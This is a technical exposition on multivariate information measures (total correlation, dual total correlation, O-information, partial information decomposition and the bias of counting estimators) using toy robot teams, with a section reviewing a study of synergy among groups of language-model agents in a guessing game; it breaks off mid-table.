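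The chain rule also limits how far the pairwise sum can exceed the total correlation. Whichever agent comes first in the order, each later agent is at least as predictable from all the agents before it as from the first agent alone. The total correlation is therefore at least the sum of the first agent's mutual informations with all the others. Adding up this inequality for each of the n possible first agents counts every pair twice, so the pairwise sum is at most n/2 times the total correlation. The copies reach this limit, with a pairwise sum of 1.5 × 2 = 3 for three robots and 5 × 9 = 45 for ten.

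### Dependence that no pair shows

The parity team shows that no such limit applies in the other direction. An observer who sees robot 1 go still gives robot 3 even odds of going, because robot 3's action also depends on robot 2's coin. The same is true of every other pair, so all three pairwise mutual informations are zero. Yet the actions of any two robots together determine what the remaining one does. If the three robots were independent, all eight combinations of actions would have probability ⅛, but in this team all three never go at once.

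A team can therefore be dependent even when the agents in every pair, and in every larger group short of the whole team, are independent. Suppose nine robots each toss a separate fair coin to decide whether to go, and the tenth goes exactly when an odd number of the others do. Any nine of the ten robots are then fully independent, but the team has a total correlation of 1 bit.

This can also happen when the dependence is imperfect. Kraskov and Grassberger (2008), in *MIC*, mention a family of three-variable examples in which the dependence can be arbitrarily weak while every pair stays independent. If robot 3 follows the parity rule in only 90% of runs, the total correlation falls to 0.531 bits, and the pairwise sum is still zero.

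In *Measuring Dependence with Matrix-based Entropy Functional*, Yu, Alesiani and colleagues (2021) use the XOR rule to warn that two-variable measures can lead to wrong conclusions about larger sets. Learning systems can fail in the same way. Koutoupis and colleagues trained models to match three kinds of input, one of which depended on the XOR of the other two to a degree they could adjust. A model that learned only from pairs stayed at chance, about 3% correct. Their method, which also compares each input with the other two combined, did better as the XOR component grew.

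When one robot goes first, the sum falls short because seeing two robots together gives more information about the third than the separate observations add up to. If robot 1 waits, which happens in two thirds of runs, robot 3 goes with probability ½, so seeing robot 1 alone gives only a weak clue about robot 3. Seeing both robots 1 and 2 shows exactly what robot 3 does. Robot 3 has 0.918 bits of mutual information with the other two together, but its separate mutual informations with them add up to only 0.503 bits.

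In this team, the three tables of pair frequencies are enough to reconstruct the joint distribution. If no two robots ever go together and each goes in a third of runs, then exactly one must go in every run. This information is lost when each table is reduced to one number and the numbers are added. The parity team's pair tables are the same as those of three robots flipping separate coins, so no calculation on pairs can recover that team's pattern.

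Only data can show how often real systems need more than pairwise measures. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (Pérez-Reche, 2026) reviews work on neurons in the retina. A model fitted only to firing rates and pairwise correlations was adequate for groups of about ten cells, but such models failed systematically in larger populations. Kraskov and Grassberger looked for signs of pairwise-independent groups when they clustered real data. They found few, and most of those were due to imprecise estimates. So exact parity is probably rare in practice, though a team that must avoid having two members in one place is quite close to the case where one robot goes first.

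Equality between the pairwise sum and the total correlation also doesn't prove that only pairs matter. Both are 1 bit for the matched pair, where the only dependence is pairwise. But they are also equal for a team of six in which three robots copy one coin and the other three follow the parity rule with coins of their own. The total correlation is 2 + 1 = 3 bits and the pairwise sum is 3 + 0 = 3 bits, because the pairwise sum is 1 bit too high for the copying trio and 1 bit too low for the parity trio. For three agents, the difference between the two figures shows whether redundancy or synergy dominates, as the next section explains.

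### What a single total leaves out

Total correlation counts every dependence exactly once, but it doesn't show which agents each one involves. The parity team and the matched pair both have a total correlation of 1 bit, even though the parity team needs all three robots to coordinate and the matched pair doesn't need robot 3.

A designer who chooses the plan with the lowest total correlation can end up with one that breaks the limits on communication. Soudijani and Dimitrova (2025), in *Synthesis of Communication Policies for Multi-Agent Systems Robust to Communication Restrictions*, planned routes for three robots through an intersection where only two at a time could share their exact positions. The plan with the lowest total correlation, 0.591 nats, required all three to coordinate at one time step, which broke the restriction. Their own method found a plan with a higher total correlation,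 0.693 nats (1 bit), in which only permitted pairs had to coordinate.

Like mutual information for two agents, the measures in this section don't identify the mechanism that produces the dependence. Three robots that all act on the same coin toss get the same score on every measure as a leader that acts on a coin toss and two followers that copy the leader.

### One agent against the rest

The remaining candidate is the mutual information between one agent and all its teammates, I(Xᵢ; all others). Removing that agent from the team lowers the total correlation by this amount, because the mutual information is the final term in the chain rule when that agent comes last.

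| Team | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Sum | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Parity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One goes first | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.918 | 2.755 | 1.170 |
| Matched pair | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The scores show that robot 3 is the uninvolved member of the matched-pair team, which the total correlation alone does not. They also detect parity, which pairwise figures do not. The measure is therefore useful for questions about a single agent, such as how well the position of a robot whose radio has failed could be guessed from the positions of all the others.

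It works less well as a measure of the whole team. An agent's score doesn't show which teammates that agent depends on. The copies and the parity team also have identical scores, although their total correlations differ by a factor of two. Adding the scores counts the same dependence several times. Even for two agents, the sum is twice their mutual information.

Rosas and colleagues show that the sum equals the total correlation plus the dual total correlation, which is the joint entropy minus each variable's entropy given all the others. They also found that, across randomly drawn distributions, the sum has a correlation of more than 0.97 with a measure of brain complexity that Tononi, Sporns and Edelman proposed in 1994. Like the sum, that measure has the same value for three copies as for three parity variables.

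### Adding and grouping agents

Since mutual information is never negative, adding an agent can't lower a team's total correlation. It stays the same only if the new agent is independent of all the existing members taken together. An agent can be independent of each member separately and still raise the total correlation, as robot 3 does in the parity team.

The chain rule adds one agent at a time, but whole groups can be combined in the same way. Cheng, Hao and Carin (2020), in *Estimating Total Correlation with Mutual Information Bounds*, prove that if a team consists of two groups A and B, then

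C(team) = C(A) + C(B) + I(A;B).

The proof multiplies and divides the ratio inside the logarithm by the joint probabilities of the two groups. The ratio then factors into three parts, one for each term.

Suppose a team has two squads of three robots, and all the robots in a squad copy the same fair coin flip. If each squad has its own coin, the team's total correlation is 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 bits, with 2 bits within each squad and 0 between them. If both squads use the same coin, it is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 bits, which agrees with the direct calculation for six copies. A researcher who treats each squad as a single agent will report only I(A;B), which is 0 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second, and omits the 4 bits within the squads in both.

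Total correlation therefore depends on what counts as an agent. Modeling a robot's wheels and arm as two separate agents, for example, adds the dependence between them to the team's total. Two published figures are comparable only if the teams were divided into agents at the same level.

Grouping can also help find subteams. Kraskov and Grassberger repeatedly merge the two most dependent variables or groups and treat the result as one variable. They tried this on electrical recordings from a pregnant woman, after separating the recordings into 24 components. The five components dominated by the mother's heartbeat formed one group, with a total correlation of about 1.43 nats, and three components with large contributions from the fetus formed another, with about 0.34 nats. However, the method starts from pairs, so nothing would lead it to join three parity robots early on.

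### Bounds

Total correlation is never negative, and its upper bound follows from the chain rule. There are n − 1 terms, and none can exceed the entropy of the agent it adds. An agent with k possible actions has an entropy of at most log k, so

0 ≤ C(X₁;…;Xₙ) ≤ (n − 1) log k.

Rosas and colleagues prove that this bound is tight. Agents reach it when they all copy one action chosen uniformly at random from k options. The three copies of a coin, for example, have a total correlation of (3 − 1) × log₂ 2 = 2 bits. Ten robots on a grid that can each move in four directions or stay put have a total correlation of at most 9 × log₂ 5 = 20.9 bits per step. For whole trajectories, k is the number of possible trajectories, so the bound rises with the length of the episode.

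A sharper bound takes into account how much the agents really vary. The joint entropy is at least as large as the largest separate entropy, and therefore

C(X₁;…;Xₙ) ≤ H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − max H(Xᵢ).

Equality requires that one agent's action determine the actions of all the others. The entropy limit is 2.755 − 0.918 = 1.837 bits for the team in which one robot goes first, and zero for a team with a fixed assignment.

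### Growth with team size

A larger team can have a much higher total correlation even if the relation between any two of its members is unchanged. Suppose a gusty wind affects the speeds of all the robots in a fleet equally, and each speed also varies independently by the same amount. If both influences are Gaussian (bell-shaped), any two speeds have a correlation coefficient of 0.5. For Gaussian variables scaled to a variance of 1, total correlation has an exact formula, which Cheng and colleagues use to test their estimates:

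C = −½ ln det Σ.

Here Σ is the matrix of correlation coefficients and det Σ is its determinant. When every coefficient is r, the determinant is (1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹ × [1 + (n − 1)r]. When r = 0.5, the determinant is 0.75 for two robots, 0.5 for three and 0.0107 for ten. The table shows the results in nats.

| Robots | Total correlation | Added by the last robot | Sum over pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
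| 3 | 0.347 | 0.203 | 0.432 |
| 10 | 2.27 | 0.299 | 6.47 |
| 100 | 32.3 | 0.342 | 712 |

The total correlation grows almost sixteenfold when the team grows from two robots to ten, although the wind affects each robot as before. Part of the increase comes from having more robots to predict. But each new robot also adds more than the one before it, because an observer who has seen more speeds can average out the individual variation and estimate the wind more accurately. With a hundred robots, the observer knows the wind almost exactly, and only the new robot's individual variation remains unpredictable. The amount each further robot adds therefore levels off at ½ ln 2 = 0.347 nats, so total correlation grows roughly in proportion to the size of the team, while the sum of mutual information over all pairs grows with the square of that size.

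### Normalising the figure

Nguyen, Mandros and Vreeken note in *Universal Dependency Analysis* (2015) that total correlation scores for groups of different sizes are generally not comparable. The obvious remedy is to divide each score by a normalizing quantity, and the table compares three such divisors. All totals are in bits.

| Team | Total correlation | Divided by n − 1 | Divided by (n − 1) log k | Divided by the entropy limit |
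|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of a fair coin | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three copies of a fair four-way choice | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Three copies, but "go" in only 1% of runs | 0.162 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 1 |
| One of three goes first | 1.170 | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.637 |
| Parity, three robots | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Parity, ten robots | 1 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Matched pair and eight independent robots | 1 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

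Dividing total correlation by n − 1 gives the average amount that each agent after the first adds to it. This average is still measured in bits or nats and has no fixed maximum, so agents with more actions can score higher for the same degree of agreement. Dividing also doesn't fully remove the effect of team size. For the robots in the wind, the average rises from 0.144 nats with two robots to 0.252 with ten and 0.327 with a hundred.

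Dividing by (n − 1) log k gives a score between 0 and 1, but it treats rarely used actions as if they were common. Three robots that always act alike score only 0.081 if they go in 1% of runs. The score also depends on how the designer lists the actions. Adding two actions that no robot uses raises k from 2 to 4 and halves every score.

Yu and colleagues divide by the entropy limit instead. The three robots that seldom go then score 1, because each one's action determines the others'. But a team can reach this maximum with almost no variation in its behaviour, and its score then depends on the few runs in which something happened. For a fixed assignment, the calculation gives 0/0, so the researcher has to choose a value. Nguyen, Mandros and Vreeken set this value to zero in their measure, which uses a related kind of entropy for real-valued data.

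Mutual information also cannot always reach the entropy limit. Suppose robot 1 goes in half of all runs and robot 2 goes in a tenth of them. Their mutual information is highest if robot 2 goes only when robot 1 does, or only when robot 1 waits. In both cases it is 0.108 bits, while the limit is robot 2's entropy of 0.469 bits. The pair then scores 0.23, the highest score possible at those frequencies.

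For two variables or two groups, Kraskov and Grassberger divide the mutual information by the joint entropy or by the larger of the two entropies. They point out that a thousand shared bits is a lot for records of a thousand bits but very little for records of a billion. Dividing total correlation by the joint entropy doesn't always give a fraction between 0 and 1. Three copies of a fair coin flip have a total correlation of 2 bits and a joint entropy of 1 bit, so they would score 2. For continuous variables such as speed, entropy grows without limit as the measurements become finer, so Kraskov and Grassberger divide by the number of variables in the two groups instead. They say their heartbeat groups would have been much worse without this step.

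All the scores that range from 0 to 1 dilute local dependence. A perfectly matched pair scores 1 by itself but 0.111 when grouped with eight independent robots, the same as a ten-robot parity team in which the dependence involves every robot. Normalising can also introduce bias. In one application in *A Bayesian alternative to mutual information for the hierarchical clustering* (2015), normalised mutual information systematically favoured very large clusters. The sampling error in estimates from recorded behaviour also tends to grow with team size, and no divisor in the table corrects for it.

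If two teams have the same size and the same actions, their total correlations can be compared directly in bits, without normalising. For teams that differ in size or in how much their members' actions vary, the share of the entropy limit is the most informative of these scores, provided that it is reported with the total correlation, the number of agents and their separate entropies. The one-against-the-rest scores then show whether a low share comes from weak dependence throughout the team or from a few members who act independently of the rest.

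## Separating redundant from synergistic dependence

The parity team and the matched pair have the same total correlation, but an observer can detect the matched pair's dependence from two robots and needs all three to detect the parity team's. Dependence is redundant when an observer can get the same information from each of several agents separately, as with copies of one coin. It is synergistic when an observer must see several agents together to detect it, as with parity. Total correlation combines both kinds in one figure. Dual total correlation, a related measure, weights them differently, so the difference between the two measures shows which kind dominates.

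### Dual total correlation

Suppose each robot keeps a log of its own choices, and one of the logs goes missing. An engineer can rebuild part of it from the other logs. The rest is private to that robot, and its size per run is the conditional entropy H(Xᵢ|others). Dual total correlation is the joint entropy minus the private parts of all the agents:

B(X₁;…;Xₙ) = H(X₁,…,Xₙ) − [H(X₁|others) + … + H(Xₙ|others)].

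Austin (2018), in *Multi-variate correlation and mixtures of product measures*, credits dual total correlation to Han and notes that later authors rediscovered it several times under new names. Rosas and colleagues call it binding entropy. They say that total correlation measures collective constraints, the limits that the team's pattern places on combinations of actions, while dual total correlation measures shared randomness, the variation that two or more agents have in common.

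Three robots with fair coins could produce eight combinations of actions. The copies use only two of them, which is a constraint of 2 bits and leaves 1 bit of variation. The parity rule allows four, which is a constraint of 1 bit and leaves 2 bits of variation. Under that rule, the engineer could rebuild any one robot's log from the other two.

For two agents, the private parts are H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y) and H(Y|X) = H(X,Y) − H(X). Subtracting both from the joint entropy gives

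B(X;Y) = H(X,Y) − [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] − [H(X,Y) − H(X)] = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y),

which is the mutual information. Total correlation and dual total correlation are therefore equal for every pair of agents, and a researcher has to choose between them only from three agents on.

The table gives both measures in bits for the four teams of three. The last column is the total correlation minus the dual total correlation.

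| Team | Joint entropy | Private parts of robots 1, 2, 3 | Total correlation | Dual total correlation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Parity | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| One goes first | 1.585 | 0, 0, 0 | 1.170 | 1.585 | −0.415 |
| Matched pair | 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In three of the teams, any two robots determine the third, so no robot has private information. In the matched pair, robot 3's coin is entirely private. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2018) get the same results for the copies, parity and the matched pair in *An information-theoretic approach to self-organisation*. They treat a rise in dual total correlation over time as the sign that a group is organising itself. A fall in joint entropy would be a poor sign, because pendulums that never interact also lose entropy as they come to rest.

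Total correlation and dual total correlation can differ more as the team grows. Ten copies of a fair coin have a total correlation of 9 bits and a dual total correlation of 1 bit, while ten parity robots have a total correlation of 1 bit and a dual total correlation of 9 bits. This ninefold ratio is the largest possible for ten agents. The two measures add up to the sum of each agent's mutual information with the rest of the team, and no term in that sum can exceed either measure, so in a team of n agents neither measure can be more than n − 1 times the other.

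### O-information

Rosas and colleagues named the difference in the last column O-information, short for "information about organisational structure":

Ω = C − B.

Redundancy dominates when the O-information is positive, and synergy dominates when it is negative. The O-information is always zero for two agents. For three agents, it equals the sum of the pairwise mutual informations minus the total correlation, so redundancy dominates when the pairwise sum is larger. For the team in which one robot goes first, the difference is 0.755 − 1.170 = −0.415 bits, so synergy dominates.

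*Statistical Dark Matter* (Liardi, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this comparison for any team size, called the O-information. It is the sum of the total correlations of the n teams formed by leaving out one agent, minus n − 2 times the total correlation of the full team. For ten copies, it is 10 × 8 − 8 × 9 = +8 bits. For ten parity robots, it is 0 − 8 × 1 = −8 bits, because any nine of them are independent. With k actions per agent, the O-information lies between −(n − 2) log k and (n − 2) log k, so these two values are the extremes for ten agents with two actions each.

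An O-information close to its maximum or minimum also bounds the mutual information between any two agents. In a team of ten agents with two actions each, an O-information of 7.5 bits implies that every pair has at least 0.5 bits of mutual information, and −7.5 bits implies that no pair has more than 0.5 bits. Values between −7 and 7 bits place no limit on the pairs.

An O-information of zero is ambiguous. If a team consists of independent subteams, its O-information is the sum of theirs, and a subteam of two always contributes zero. Any collection of independent pairs therefore has zero O-information, however strong the dependence within each pair. The six-robot team in which three robots copy a coin and three follow the parity rule also has zero O-information, because the first three contribute +1 and the other three contribute −1. Computing the O-information of smaller groups distinguishes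 these cases. The sum C + B also helps, because it is zero only when all the agents are independent.

### Why interaction information fails for larger teams

An older measure, McGill's interaction information, is the same as O-information for three agents:

I(X₁;X₂;X₃) = I(X₁;X₂) − I(X₁;X₂|X₃).

Interaction information measures how much the mutual information between two agents falls once an observer knows what a third did. If three agents all copy the same fair coin flip, any two have 1 bit of mutual information, which falls to zero when the observer sees the third, so the interaction information is +1 bit. Suppose instead that three robots choose 0 or 1 at random, subject to their sum being even. Any two have no mutual information until the observer sees the third, and then they have 1 bit, so the interaction information is −1 bit. Some authors define the measure with the opposite sign.

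The definition extends to four agents in the same way: the four-agent value is the ordinary three-agent value minus the three-agent value given the fourth agent. In a parity team of four, any three robots are independent, so the ordinary three-agent value is 0. Given the fourth robot's action, the other three follow a parity rule, which has a value of −1. The four-agent value is therefore 0 − (−1) = +1. Four copies of a coin also score 1 − 0 = +1, so the measure gives the same result for complete redundancy and complete synergy. With a fifth parity robot, the score is −1 again.

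Rosas and colleagues make this alternation their case for O-information, which is −2 bits for four parity robots and −3 for five, against +2 and +3 for copies. It avoids the problem because it is always a sum of three-way interaction informations, in which some of the three members are groups. For four agents,

Ω = I(X₂; X₁; X₃,X₄) + I(X₃; X₁,X₂; X₄),

where a comma joins agents into a group. Each term is −1 for parity and +1 for copies.

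### What a shared signal can produce

Suppose a signal S reaches every agent, and each agent then acts with its own independent randomness. The signal might be a traffic light or the result of a coin toss that a dispatcher broadcasts. The team's dual total correlation can't exceed the information that its actions carry about the signal:

B(X₁;…;Xₙ) ≤ I(X₁,…,Xₙ;S).

The proof compares each agent's private part with what the signal leaves uncertain:

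1. Extra knowledge never raises average uncertainty, so H(Xᵢ|others) is at least H(Xᵢ|others,S).
2. Given the signal, the other agents provide no further information about agent i, so H(Xᵢ|others,S) equals H(Xᵢ|S).
3. Replacing every private part in the definition of B with this smaller or equal quantity gives B ≤ H(X₁,…,Xₙ) − [H(X₁|S) + … + H(Xₙ|S)].
4. Because the agents act independently given the signal, the bracket equals H(X₁,…,Xₙ|S). The right-hand side is then the mutual information between the actions and the signal.

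A signal with k possible values has an entropy of at most log k, so the dual total correlation can't exceed log k either. Austin states this bound for mixtures of k independent patterns of behaviour.

When agents' actions depend on each other only through a shared signal, the total correlation can exceed the information the actions carry about that signal, but the dual total correlation cannot. If n robots all obey a light that is red or green with equal probability, their actions carry 1 bit about the light and the dual total correlation is 1 bit, but the total correlation is n − 1 bits. If ten robots each independently disobey the light 10% of the time, their actions carry 0.997 bits about the light, the dual total correlation is 0.978 bits and the total correlation is 4.31 bits. Austin (2017), in *Measure Concentration and the Weak Pinsker Property*, shows that for this kind of team the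 total correlation keeps growing in proportion to the number of agents, while the dual total correlation levels off at about 1 bit.

The bound also gives the minimum size of the broadcast needed to coordinate a team by broadcast alone. The team in which one robot goes first needs at least 1.585 bits per run, which is the entropy of the dispatcher's pick. Ten parity robots need at least 9 bits, so the broadcast would have to settle the whole pattern of actions, even though their total correlation is only 1 bit. This minimum applies only to broadcasts, and parity robots can also coordinate by passing messages. Each of the first nine robots tosses its own coin and sends the next robot a one-bit message stating whether the number of robots going so far is odd. The tenth robot then acts on the message it receives.

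The broadcast needed can be larger than the dual total correlation. Its exact size is Wyner's common information, the least information a signal can carry about the actions while making them independent given the signal. *Wyner's Common Information* (2013) extends this quantity from two variables to any number and notes that it never falls when variables are added, although one would expect a larger group to have less in common. Austin also proves an approximate converse of the bound. If the dual total correlation is small relative to the number of agents, changing the actions of a small fraction of agents, on average, would make the team behave exactly like one that follows a shared signal.

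A shared signal can produce redundancy, as the light does, or synergy, as the dispatcher does. The robots never interact, and their actions are independent once the dispatcher has picked one of them, so negative O-information does not prove that agents influence one another.

The O-information can rule out one common explanation for synergy, though. In *Environment-Driven Emergence of Higher-Order Collective Behavior*, Abril-Bermúdez, Fisher and colleagues (2026) consider agents that don't interact but all feel one Gaussian influence, like the robots in the gusty wind, and that each have their own Gaussian noise. The influence may be stronger for some agents than for others, as long as its strength changes over time in the same proportion for all. They prove that the O-information is then never negative, for any number of agents. For three robots in the wind, it is 0.432 − 0.347 = +0.085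 nats. If a researcher finds a negative O-information in such a fleet, wind of this kind can't be the whole explanation, although it may be part of it. The robots may influence each other, or their exposure to the wind may change in different ways over time.

For three Gaussian variables, there is always synergy when the product of the three correlation coefficients is negative. If all three coefficients are 0.4, the O-information is +0.045 nats. If one of them is −0.4 instead, the O-information is −0.207 nats. The mutual information of each pair is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the square of the coefficient.

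### Partial information decomposition

O-information shows only which kind of dependence is larger. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, is an attempt to measure redundancy and synergy separately. It requires a target Y, such as the team's success or one robot's action, and treats the other variables as sources of information about it. With two sources, there are four parts: redundant information R, which either source provides; unique information U₁ and U₂, which only one source provides; and synergistic information S, which requires both. They have to satisfy

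I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁,

I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂,

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S.

For some teams, these equations determine every part if we assume that no part is negative. If robot 3's action is the target, the copies have 1 bit of redundancy and the parity team has 1 bit of synergy, and the other parts are zero in both teams. In the matched pair, robot 1 provides 1 bit of unique information about robot 2.

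In general, however, there are three equations for four unknowns. When one robot goes first, robots 1 and 2 each have 0.252 bits of information about robot 3, and together they have 0.918 bits. If the two amounts of 0.252 bits are the same information, the redundancy R is 0.252 bits and the synergy S is 0.667 bits. If they are entirely different, R is zero and S is 0.415 bits. Intermediate values also fit. Only the difference R − S is certain, which is the interaction information of −0.415 bits.

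Determining the values requires an additional rule for measuring redundancy, and researchers disagree about which to use. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe a common choice, the minimum of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y). This rule is standard for Gaussian variables but can give odd results for other variables. Suppose two robots each toss a fair coin, and the target Y is a record of both results. Each robot's result provides 1 bit about the record, so the rule gives 1 bit of redundancy, even though the two results are independent.

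One could instead require that the redundancy about such a record equal the mutual information between the sources, which is zero here. But this requirement fails to keep every part nonnegative in the parity team when the target is the record of all three actions. No two robots' actions share any information, so no two robots have any redundancy. However, robot 1's action can be read either from robot 1 or from the other two together, so robot 1 and that pair have 1 bit of redundancy. The same is true of robots 2 and 3. These three separate bits add up to 3, while the record contains only 2 bits, so some other part would have to be negative.

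Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that some of the proposed requirements are incompatible and that no version is best for every purpose. They advise choosing one to suit the data. The number of parts grows so fast with the number of variables that a full decomposition is impractical for six or more. Researchers instead decompose small groups of agents and combine the results, or use a summary such as O-information.

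### Models that miss synergy

Fitting a statistical model to a team's behaviour before measuring dependence may remove the synergy. Liardi and colleagues prove that the O-information is never negative in a tree-structured model, in which each variable depends directly on at most one other. For the chain of robots that copy each other with 90% accuracy, the O-information equals the mutual information between robots 1 and 3, which is +0.320 bits. Synergy can appear when one variable depends on several others, as robot 3 does in the parity team. Analysts often prefer trees partly because finding the best tree takes much less computation than finding the best model with such dependencies.

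Liardi and colleagues also tested models that reproduce how often each variable takes each value and how each pair varies together, but assume no further structure. They fitted these models to randomly generated systems with higher-order dependence. The fitted models had a higher O-information and a lower value of C + B than the original systems, which together indicate that synergy had disappeared. The loss grew with the number of variables. The fitted means and covariances were on average within 1% of the originals, so poor fitting was not the cause. Factor analysis, which explains many variables by a few hidden ones, lost more synergy the fewer hidden variables it used.

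In the extreme case of the parity team, a pairwise model represents the team as three independent coins, so the total correlation drops from 1 bit to zero. But pairwise models can capture some synergy. When one robot goes first, the pair frequencies determine the whole distribution, so the model preserves the O-information of −0.415 bits.

How much this matters depends on how common synergy is. Synergy dominates in most possible systems. If one draws the joint distribution of many two-action agents uniformly at random, the expected O-information falls by about 0.19 nats with each agent added. Among random Gaussian systems of eight variables, Liardi and colleagues needed more than a thousand draws to find one in which redundancy dominated. Real teams are not random draws, however, and a team whose members all respond to the same few signals may well be mostly redundant. Liardi and colleagues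 used only synthetic data and left open whether real systems lean towards synergy to the same degree, since robustness to errors favours redundancy.

### Synergy in groups of language-model agents

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied these ideas to groups of ten language-model agents playing a guessing game. In every round, each agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see each other's guesses or know the size of the group. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

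If ten agents reason alike and always name the same whole number, they cannot reach a target total of 237, because their total jumps from 230 to 240. Some agents have to guess higher than others, so the game rewards complementary behaviour.

Riedl used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the agents received only the rules and advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. In the persona condition, each agent also received an invented name, profession and personality. In the "theory of mind" condition, the agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might guess and adjust their own guesses to complement the group.

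The main measures concern prediction over time, unlike the total correlation or O-information of a single round. Riedl expressed each guess as a deviation from an equal share of the target and sorted the deviations into high and low. For each pair of agents, Riedl then used partial information decomposition to split the information that their current guesses gave about their next guesses, and took the median synergy over all pairs as the group's score. A second test compared how well the group's total error predicted its own next value with the sum of the predictions from individual agents. A third measured how well three agents together predicted the next error, and whether they did better than the best pair among them.

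All the agents receive the same feedback, which is a common cause, and their guesses converge over time even without coordination. Riedl therefore compared the scores with those from shuffled data. One shuffle swapped guesses among the agents within a round, which removes stable roles. Another rearranged short blocks of rounds, which breaks links over time. Riedl also subtracted time trends and, in some tests, the behaviour of simulated agents that follow a simple midpoint strategy.

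The evidence for synergy was mixed. On the pairwise measure, 37% of plain groups, 44% of persona groups and 18% of theory-of-mind groups scored significantly above the shuffled data. On the test using the group's total error, only 3.5% of individual groups did, no more than the 5% expected by chance, although tests that pooled the groups were significant.

The choice of baseline also changed which groups appeared synergistic. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two and removed time trends, the plain and persona groups showed pairwise synergy and the theory-of-mind groups did not. With the simulated agents as the baseline, the result reversed. Riedl considers the simulated baseline the stricter test because it removes patterns that arise when each agent follows the feedback on its own.

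The agents in the theory-of-mind groups took on more distinct roles, and these were the only groups in which sets of three agents predicted the next error better than the baseline. But three agents predicted it no better than the best two. Riedl concludes that alignment between pairs kept the groups stable, and describes their collective state as "informationally redundant".

Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Riedl then examined whether synergy and redundancy in the first ten rounds predicted which groups would win. Riedl used only those rounds because groups that fail play longer and have more time to develop patterns. About 23% of groups had already finished by then, and Riedl reweighted the rest to compensate. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but their interaction did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). A higher level of one increased the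 benefit of the other by 27% on the log-odds scale.

This is consistent with the idea that a team needs both a common direction and different roles, but it is weak evidence that synergy causes success, because Riedl randomly assigned the prompts, not the levels of synergy and redundancy. A separate analysis of whether the theory-of-mind prompt improved performance by raising synergy fell just short of significance (p = 0.053), though Riedl calls the effect significant in the appendix. Riedl also acknowledges that the study used only one task, that synergy is hard to estimate from short records, and that measures based on pairs miss synergy among larger groups.

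Riedl repeated the experiment with 100 groups per condition for each of four other models. The table shows how often the groups won.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Success rates were higher with personas than without them in all four models, but in three of them the rate was lower when agents were also told to think about others than with personas alone. Qwen3 agents often got stuck reasoning endlessly about what the others were doing, until Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

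Riedl and Rosas later used the experiment to argue that researchers should call a group's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They concede that the theory doesn't determine what counts as a part, which target to use, what time span to measure over, or how to define redundancy. They answer the objection that simpler measures would do by saying that mutual information is useful but mixes redundancy with synergy. They write that the theory-of-mind prompt shifts groups "toward synergy dominance". The original results don't clearly support this, since those groups had the lowest share of significant pairwise synergy and showed no gain from adding a third agent.

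## Estimating total correlation from recorded behaviour

The teams in the earlier sections followed rules with known probabilities. A researcher who has only a log of episodes must first estimate them, and the errors in those estimates don't cancel out. With too few episodes, agents that act independently will appear to depend on each other.

### Counting

The simplest method is the plug-in estimator, also called the counting estimator. The researcher counts how often each joint action occurred, divides each count by the number of samples N, and puts these frequencies into the formula for total correlation.

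Suppose a log covers 1,000 runs of the two robots that choose valleys. In 437 runs, the first robot took the top valley and the second took the bottom one. In 461 runs, they did the reverse. Both took the top valley in 55 runs and the bottom one in 47. The first robot therefore took the top valley in 492 runs and the second in 516. The estimated entropies of their choices are 0.9998 and 0.9993 bits, and the estimated joint entropy is 1.4744 bits, so the estimated total correlation is 0.525 bits.

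The estimate's standard error can be calculated from the same table. The estimate is the average over runs of log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))], which is about 0.8 or 0.9 when the robots differed and about −2.2 or −2.4 when they did not. These values have a standard deviation of 0.949 bits. Dividing by √1000 gives a standard error of 0.030 bits, and a 95% interval of roughly 0.525 ± 0.059 bits. If the robots really differ in 90% of runs, the true value is 0.531 bits, which is well inside the interval.

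This interval works only when the agents are clearly dependent. If they are independent, the logarithm is zero for every joint action, so the standard error shrinks towards zero. The researcher then needs one of the tests described below.

### Why counting overstates dependence

By chance, some joint actions appear too often in a log and others too rarely. This makes the log look less even than the team's real behaviour, so the estimated entropy is too low on average. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves this for any distribution and shows that the shortfall is about (K − 1)/(2N) nats for K possible outcomes and N recorded samples.

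Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, extends the result to two variables by adding and subtracting the entropy biases. The same works for a team. If agent i has kᵢ actions and the team has K possible joint actions, the separate entropies are together too low by Σ(kᵢ − 1)/(2N) and the joint entropy is too low by (K − 1)/(2N). The estimated total correlation is therefore too high by about

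(K − 1 − Σ(kᵢ − 1)) / (2N) nats.

The table applies this to robots that each toss a separate fair coin, using 10,000 samples. Their true total correlation is zero, so the last column is entirely error. Both error columns are in nats.

| Robots | Joint actions | Bias formula | Average estimate |
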